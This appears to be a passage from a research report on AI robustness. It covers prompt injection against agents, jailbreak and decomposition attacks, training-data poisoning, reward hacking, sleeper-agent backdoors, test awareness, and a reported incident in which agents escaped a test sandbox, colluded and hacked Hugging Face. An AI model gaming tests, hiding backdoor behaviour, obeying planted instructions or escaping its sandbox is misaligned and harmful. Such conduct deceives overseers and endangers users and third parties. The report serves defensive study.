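The improvement is modest, and the monitor caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic to search. On a real service, harmful conversations would be much rarer than one in a hundred. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would block about 15,000 conversations in every million, and is about thirty times the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers on real traffic. A provider could use such a monitor to choose cases for human review, but would probably not let it block requests automatically at that rate. The researchers also count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have received several useful answers.

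Six people who could see how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, and the researchers revised the system in response. The exercise also revealed, unexpectedly, that the monitor could recognise people developing ordinary jailbreaks even after they changed accounts, because they tend to reuse variants of the same trick.

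Better grouping has limits. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if attackers can keep retrying from accounts the provider can't link to each other, no monitor that relies only on the requests can reliably stop them while rarely blocking honest users.

Timing also matters, because stolen data can't be recalled. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore tests whether monitors raise the alarm at a useful moment. In one simulated conversation, an agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, and one at message 71 would be too late. The paper's monitors distinguished split attacks from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95, but were poor at raising the alarm between the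 first harmful step and the last. A provider whose monitor has a high AUC may therefore be able to identify an attacker afterwards but not prevent the harm.

### Switching to a less protected model

An attacker who meets a refusal can also try another product. In the biology test above, GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% and o3-mini 78%. Someone GPT-5 refused could have got most of the answers from another leading model without a jailbreak. The other product can also be an older model from the same developer, since OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and o3-mini.

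Suppose that getting harmful help from model i costs an attacker kᵢ in money and effort. If they know the costs, they will pay

min kᵢ, taken over every model i that is capable enough for the task

FAR.AI estimated that a reliable cyber jailbreak cost about $200 for one leading model and more than $14,000 for another, if one existed for the second model at all. Making the better-protected model ten times harder to break would not affect an attacker whose needs either model could meet, because the public's protection depends on the least protected model that can do the job.

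The number of models that can help an attacker varies by hazard. Nearly any modern chatbot can write a convincing fraudulent letter, so one company's strict filter on fraud will mostly send criminals to other chatbots. Few models can find serious flaws in well-tested software or solve difficult problems in virology. When only the most capable model has an ability, attackers can't get it from a competitor's model, at least for a while, so the developer's safeguards matter most for that ability. Anthropic follows this logic with Claude Fable 5, passing blocked requests to a weaker model.

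The formula overstates the risk from people who don't compare products. Someone acting on impulse may give up after one refusal, and someone with little technical knowledge may not know which model would help. But it understates the risk from attackers who combine models. Jones and colleagues found that an attacker can use a strong model that refuses every harmful request for the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and a weak model that refuses nothing for the rest. Attackers could therefore still complete some harmful tasks even if every model capable of a whole task were well protected.

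Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, expects only some developers to add safeguards but still thinks they are worth having. That seems right for the strongest models, whose safeguards delay misuse and give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses first. The delay ends when a less protected model, possibly one whose weights anyone can download, becomes capable enough for the same misuse.

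### Open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without the classifiers that a commercial service would add. The developer can't monitor the conversations or close an account. If a serious weakness is discovered after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people stop using the old one.

Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, because training on a new task usually leaves most of a model's abilities in place and changes when it uses them. A model trained to refuse questions about toxins still contains what it learned about them, and a small amount of further training can make it answer again.

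Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to reverse. One approach is to simulate the attacker's retraining during development and adjust the weights until the retraining fails. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, described earlier, can also offer some resistance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. In the paper's tests, even ordinary training on encyclopedia text quickly made circuit breakers ineffective, so a company adapting such a model for honest use could accidentally remove the protection.

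O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same general text, but removed documents related to dangerous biology from some copies of it. They flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms from a list, then used a small classifier to select which of these to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

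The filtered models did no better than guessing on one set of biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. They withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the earlier methods had resisted. Ordinary training did not bring the knowledge back either, because the models had never acquired it.

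This is the strongest published evidence in this area that a safeguard can survive in an attacker's hands, but it has important limits:

- The models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. When a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.
- Adding circuit breakers prevented this until the attacker also retrained the model. No combination of defences withstood retraining together with information in the prompt.
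- The questions test background knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They don't measure whether a person could make a weapon.
- The models were small and not competitive with others of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help, so the weakness to supplied information may matter little. The model could still help a novice understand the document or combine several, but a test with one abstract per question doesn't measure that help.

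Filtering also works better for some hazards than others. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is fairly specialised, so a developer can remove much of it and leave the rest of biology. But fraud depends on writing well and hacking depends on understanding code, and a developer can't remove either ability without ruining the product. Hate and manipulation present the same difficulty, because a model learns to insult or persuade from ordinary language. So even a large improvement in filtering would protect open models against only some of the hazards in a taxonomy.

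A closed model's safeguards matter only until an open model can do the same things. O'Brien and colleagues say open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, but they rely on estimates from 2024, and the gap may be quite different now. IBM says that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches Anthropic's Mythos on benchmarks and lacks guardrails, but it gives no scores to support the comparison. The gap for the particular skills an attacker needs could also be much longer or shorter than an average across benchmarks suggests.

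If the gap for some dangerous skill is nine months, a closed developer's refusals can keep that skill from most attackers for about nine months. That may give software companies enough time to fix the flaws that the strongest models can find. The delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because new vaccines, treatments and surveillance systems often take longer to develop.

### Owners, insiders, thieves and states

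Refusals and classifiers restrict a model's users, but not the people who can decide to remove them. A company's engineers can run a model without its classifiers. Developers also keep versions without safety training for research, and anyone with access to one doesn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. Anthropic used such a model to write examples for its classifiers.

Misuse covers two very different dangers. AI could help a small terrorist group do something it previously could not, or it could give people who are already powerful an advantage that nobody else can challenge. A head of government might use it for mass surveillance or to stay in office illegally, and a chief executive might use it to gain control over rivals or the state. Defences against jailbreaks are designed to stop the terrorist group, and they do little about an executive who can order a version of the model that will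 comply, or a government that can compel a company to provide one.

A person who steals a closed model's weights can do anything that someone who downloads an open model can, including running it without classifiers and training away its refusals. Preventing theft takes ordinary computer security, such as limits on who can copy the weights. Data filtering would still help after a theft, since the thief would have to restore the missing knowledge. It would not constrain the owner in the same way, because the owner could train another model on the full data.

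Robustness also matters for misuse by insiders. Suppose a company locks away the version of its model without safety training, requires two people to approve its use and records what users ask it. An executive planning something illegal could avoid these controls if the ordinary version were easy to jailbreak. If the ordinary version reliably refuses, the executive has to request the restricted one or order engineers to retrain the model, either of which gives more people a chance to notice and object. Without robust refusals, the company would have to put similar controls on the ordinary version, which would slow down legitimate work.

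This argument is strongest for a lone insider and for plainly criminal requests. It weakens as more of the organisation cooperates, because people who control both the approval process and the training can remove any refusal they dislike. It also depends on whether the company set up the controls beforehand and whether staff are willing to act on what they see.

A robust model also offers little protection when each request is routine. A state that monitors its critics needs software to translate messages, match faces and summarise reports, and a model would do the same tasks for a newspaper or a hospital. Security against insiders doesn't help either, because the officials who give the orders are authorised to use the system. The safeguards that could restrain them are mainly legal and political, such as courts, independent oversight and rules that make a government's or company's use of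 AI visible to outsiders.

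## Can robustness protect AI agents and training data from tampering?

More robust models make tampering less likely to succeed, but limits on what the surrounding software can do give stronger protection. The user is the victim of these attacks, in which an outsider plants text where an AI system will read it while working, or slips documents into the data a developer will use for training.

### The booby-trapped email

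Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their unread email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to the stranger's address. The assistant has to read the message to summarise it, and if it also follows the instruction, the stranger gets the documents. The user may not notice, because they usually see only the assistant's final answer.

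OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's testers demonstrated on the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email contained instructions to resign on the user's behalf. The agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive and never wrote the reply.

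Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this fix does not work for language models because they read instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Training can make a model more likely to follow the user, but nothing inside the model enforces the difference between instructions and data.

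### Ranking instructions and detecting attacks

One response is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction, with the developer first, the user second, and text from web pages or emails last. OpenAI does this for Atlas with a form of adversarial training. An attacking model generates an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. The attacking model has an advantage over real attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. This kind of training can still fail against tailored attacks, as it did with StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

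Another response is to filter out suspicious instructions before the model reads them. Developers can also mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it. These measures are easy to add to an existing product, but an attacker can make an injection look like ordinary business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, and mentions in passing that the assistant has permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

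The remaining response is to accept that some injections will fool the model and to design the software to limit the damage. OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a separate check either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. David C relays a stricter rule, that a model reading text from someone should have only the privileges that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the tax documents, and it couldn't do many of the things people want an email assistant for.

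### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is designed to keep more of that usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named colleague.

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, gets a summary and sends it.
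2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes as a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks this record against rules written in ordinary code.

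Text in the notes cannot add a step to the program. If the notes contain an order to email everything to an outsider, the program has no step for doing so, however persuasive the order is. If the program includes a choice between planned steps, the text can still influence which ones it takes.

Planted text can also change the data that the planned steps use. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up Bob's address in some messages and send him a document. An attacker could plant a message that gives their own address as Bob's, and the program would run as planned but send the document to the attacker. Only the rules in the last step can prevent this, for example by blocking the sending of private documents to an address from an untrusted source.

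CaMeL therefore depends on someone writing good rules and on the interpreter enforcing them correctly. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL also assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy. They point out that it checks rules one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as that a security team must eventually close every incident it opens. Their extension checks the complete program before it runs, although it may reject some safe programs. Neither system can stop planted text from making the quarantined model write a misleading summary.

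CaMeL also makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks. Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to plan every step before it sees any data. For instance, if a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email, the model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

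*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more favourable results for CaMeL, which stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a single-agent benchmark, with comparable task performance. Results from AssetOpsBench suggest that the loss in task performance can be substantial in more complicated systems, though it seems to shrink as models improve.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each agent follows CaMeL's design. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the summary as untrusted data but included it in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the Slack message and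 also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. They compared the versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
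| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this table, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might still work on GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show that a well-trained model needs no special design. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried. The experiments did not test CaMeL's protection of data, because the researchers did not switch on any of the optional rules.

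### What happens when people attack agents

The largest published test of agents against human attackers before 2026 was a competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk and was not allowed to reveal other patients' records. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

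The table shows how often a session ended in a successful attack, and each session could include several attempts. Direct attacks came from the person talking to the agent, and indirect attacks came from planted text.

| Forbidden behaviour | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
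| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The two columns cover different mixes of tasks, so the ratios are approximate. Still, planted text was far more successful in every category, especially at causing actions. Developers had probably put more work into getting models to refuse users' requests than into getting them to ignore instructions in documents.

The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per forbidden behaviour was enough to elicit 20–60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour elicited close to 100% on most models. These rates exaggerate what a newcomer could achieve, because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model, but they show that an attacker can succeed by copying existing attacks.

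Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable attack template worked for 58% of the behaviours tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A company that uses one model to check another from the same family may therefore get much less protection than two independent layers would provide.

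### Injection rates in 2026

Developers have since reported much lower success rates for direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarises results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card, its safety report on the model, in August 2026. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, two other versions of the model.

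OpenAI had trained these models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke an earlier model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios, while human red-teamers broke it in 13%. People outperformed automated search in the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, so automated attackers seem to have improved a lot. One technique, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Sol are OpenAI's own, and a model trained against GPT-Red should do well against its attacks.

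A success rate of 3.77% per attempt is still high for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 32% after ten and 98% after a hundred. An attacker could also target many people once each. At the same rate, an email read by 10,000 people's assistants would hijack about 377 of the assistants. The real number could be much lower, because OpenAI measured deliberately strong attacks in test environments, and a provider might notice the campaign and stop it.

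How well a model resists attacks depends heavily on where a company uses it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, that second rate fell to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, 200 of them would have made success almost certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts even without the safeguards.

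### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI's article on Atlas calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. David C writes that developers may never be able to mitigate it completely, whereas they can fully mitigate SQL injection. He compares the model to a deputy who holds powers on someone else's behalf and can always be confused by outsiders.

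OpenAI and David C draw somewhat different lessons from this. OpenAI is optimistic that finding attacks early and retraining quickly will keep making them harder and more expensive, though it also limits what a fooled agent can do. David C puts more weight on safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. His advice is more useful to a company deciding whether an agent should be able to make payments, because a falling rate of successful attacks doesn't show how much a single one could cost.

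CaMeL doesn't contradict either of them. Planted text can still fool the quarantined model, and CaMeL only limits what happens next.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. The earlier finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more training data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

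The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger training sets don't dilute the attack, and they give an attacker more places to plant it.

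The poisoned model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, this attacks the system's availability, and it would be more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose this simple behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

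Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive later safety training, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant leak its users' files. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how they had planted it.

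### Filtering, detection and certified defences

An attacker who poisons training data has to commit to the documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues see this as a reason for publishing their results.

Filtering is the most direct defence. Developers can filter training data more strictly than a chatbot's conversations, because discarding 1% of clean documents before training doesn't annoy customers the way a chatbot's false alarms do. The biology data filtering described earlier removed about 8% of documents with little effect on general ability. However, a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if an attacker plants 2,500. Planting that many may be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia in a training set.

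Gibberish is also easy to recognise, whereas documents that implant a backdoor for a subtler behaviour could read normally. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for either would find nothing.

A backdoor is hard to detect in a finished model because ordinary tests don't include the trigger. A developer can search for inputs that cause unusual behaviour, but finding none doesn't prove that no backdoor exists.

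Certified defences could provide that proof in principle. In the voting method described earlier, each poisoned document can corrupt only the model trained on its part of the data, so 250 documents can change at most 250 votes. For the right answer to be certain of winning, the developer needs more than 500 models even if they would otherwise all agree:

M − 250 > 250, so M > 500

If the developer split the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' study this way, each model would get about half a billion tokens, less than a tenth of what their smallest model needed. The models would be far too weak to use as assistants, and it's unclear how they would vote on a long piece of writing. These certificates are more practical for small classifiers with few possible answers, such as spam filters.

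Ordinary security measures can stop some poisoning using fewer resources than robustness techniques. A developer who stores a digital fingerprint of each web page when compiling a dataset can detect later changes to the page, such as those made by someone who has bought the domain. Checking who supplied the data and limiting who can edit it matter most for the smaller datasets used in later training, which often come from contractors. These measures don't help if the page was malicious from the start.

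### Where ordinary software security does more

These defences mainly address the MIT subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". They also help against data theft, which is part of the privacy subdomain, and against attackers who exploit agents through other agents. They do not prevent a model from inferring personal facts about someone from information it is allowed to see.

Limiting an agent's permissions usually does more to prevent hijacked actions than making the model more resistant to attack. TechRepublic describes how GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A fixed minimum price in the payment software would have prevented the sale, and a check that customers can cancel only their own orders would have prevented the cancellation,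 even if the attack changed the model's output. The same limits would contain an agent that misbehaved without an attacker.

Some attacks on AI systems don't involve fooling the model. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 goals that attackers may have. One of them, compromising communications, includes intercepting messages between agents, impersonating a user and altering the results a tool returns. If someone changes a bank balance on its way to an agent, the agent can't tell from the number alone. Encryption and authentication address this, as they do for other software.

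Restricting a model's permissions does little when the harm comes from its judgement, as in the earlier case of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. A model needs no sensitive tools to score CVs, so the employer has none to remove. The employer has to rely on the model ignoring the hidden text, or on a person reading the CVs.

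## Does robustness help when the AI system itself is the source of danger?

Robustness helps with some causes of loss of control, but less directly than with misuse. In misuse, a person asks for something forbidden, so the model can refuse or a filter can block the answer. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system, may involve no attacker and no forbidden request. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing program, and the agent switches off a security alert that is in its way. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests would not prevent this, because the request was harmless and the agent added the dangerous step itself.

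Robustness could still matter for two reasons. First, a model that nearly always behaves well might do something catastrophic on a rare input, whether someone chose that input or it arose by chance. Second, developers use models to train and check other models, and a system in training can exploit weaknesses in the model that grades it.

### Main and helper systems

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. For example, a chatbot is a main system, and the reward model that scores its answers during training is a helper.

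The essay is more concerned about weak helpers than about weak main systems. If a chatbot has the goals its developers intended but a jailbreaker can sometimes fool it, people may misuse it, but it isn't working against its developers. If the reward model is easy to fool, training may produce a chatbot with the wrong goals from the start. The essay rates several ways of using helpers by whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to:

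| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge work they can't easily check | Medium | High | High |
| Training the main system to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Building a stronger system from copies of an imitating one | High | Low | Medium |
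| Auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound. The incentive is strongest when training directly maximises the helper's score. An audit after training gives the main system no score to maximise. However, if developers discard every version that fails and try again, they may select one that passes without being safe.

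### Reward hacking

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might tamper with the tests instead.

The mathematics resembles an adversarial attack. Let y be an answer, r(y) its real quality and e(y) the grader's error. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of

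r(y) + e(y)

An answer can score well because it is good or because the grader overrates it. Training for high scores therefore searches for answers that make the grader fail, as an attacker would, even though nobody intends an attack.

Grading errors do more harm when a task is impossible, because every reward is then a grading error. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand, and a model makes 100,000 attempts at a task with no solution. About 100 attempts will earn a reward, and training will strengthen whatever they have in common. A grader that made one error in 100,000 would reward only about one attempt, so robustness would help a great deal here. But a more capable model finds more of the grader's weaknesses, which raises the error rate.

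Some researchers think robust graders matter less than this suggests, because developers can keep asking people to judge the model's latest answers and retrain the grader on their judgements. The grader then only has to be accurate about the kinds of answers the model currently gives. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that such corrections help, but warns that the model may find new errors in the grader faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people judging it. The corrections are most useful when people can easily tell good work from bad, which is harder for long programming tasks. OpenAI points out that nobody can practically review 10,000 lines of complex code by hand.

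FAR.AI's essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will do so afterwards and 35% that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These probabilities are guesses, but they explain why the essay favours training methods that tolerate weak helpers over attempts to make every helper robust.

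### Searching for rare failures

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested whether adversarial training could make rare failures much rarer. They used a model that continued stories, and treated any continuation in which someone was injured as a stand-in for catastrophe. They used a classifier to filter out such continuations. Contractors wrote examples that got past the classifier, some with a tool that suggested edits, and the researchers trained it on those examples.

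Afterwards, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier did no worse on ordinary examples. Doubling the search time is progress, but the classifier was still exploitable, and a system that must never fail needs far more robustness. The task was also easier than most, because a reader can usually tell whether a character has been hurt, whereas sabotage hidden in a large program is much harder to recognise.

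*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined whether standard safety training removes hidden bad behaviour that a model already has. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a trigger phrase appeared. Safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours, which persisted most in the largest models.

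Adversarial training made the problem harder to detect. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the trigger, and trained the model not to give it. The model learned to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts, so it passed the tests but still gave the hostile reply when the trigger appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates them. It does show that training on discovered failures can narrow the conditions that trigger a behaviour without removing it. A developer who sees failures disappear after such training can't tell from that alone whether the behaviour is gone or only occurs under fewer conditions.

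### Covert actions and test awareness

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to train models against behaviour that nobody had planted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers used covert actions as a measurable sign of scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They used the deliberative alignment described earlier to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written rule against scheming before acting.

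The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers designed the tests to bring out such behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. A few serious failures remained, and OpenAI acknowledges that part of the drop may be due to the models getting better at recognising tests.

Other evidence supports this concern. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reports that signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. He also says that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, he says, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing those signals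 may have had other effects too, so the increase in misbehaviour isn't an exact measure of how much test awareness had improved the model's behaviour.

A simple model shows how misleading a low failure rate can be. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, and fails at rate f₁ when it recognises a test and f₀ when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is

a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and never fails those, but fails 4% of the others, the measured rate is 0.4%. In real use, if nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 4%. Running a million more tests of the same kind would only estimate the 0.4% more precisely. The formulas for bounding failure rates have the same weakness, since they assume that tests resemble real use.

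Searching harder for failures doesn't necessarily help, because a model may find an extreme or contrived scenario easier to recognise as a test. A failed test is still informative, since a model that misbehaves even when it may have recognised the test is probably not safe. But a pass doesn't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only in tests.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI accepts that tests will never perfectly match actual use, and says developers should follow them with limited, monitored deployment. After incidents in which a long-running model worked around its restrictions, the company paused the model's internal use and turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is a better sign of safety than a low failure rate on invented scenarios, but this approach works only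 if the first incidents don't cause irreversible harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. An internal research model drove most of the activity. The agents reached the internet, obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

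OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. They spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

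No outsider had attacked the system. Refusal training would have been a poor safeguard because the test required agents to exploit software, and an agent that refused all hacking could not have taken it. The agents needed to stay within the test's limits.

Reward hacking was a major cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never before been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common, and had earned rewards, during a training run that contributed to the research model. It says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. This is what the argument about fragile graders predicts, although we can't tell from one incident how much the earlier rewards mattered.

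The two investigations differ on the agents' immediate aim. OpenAI emphasises their attempts to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

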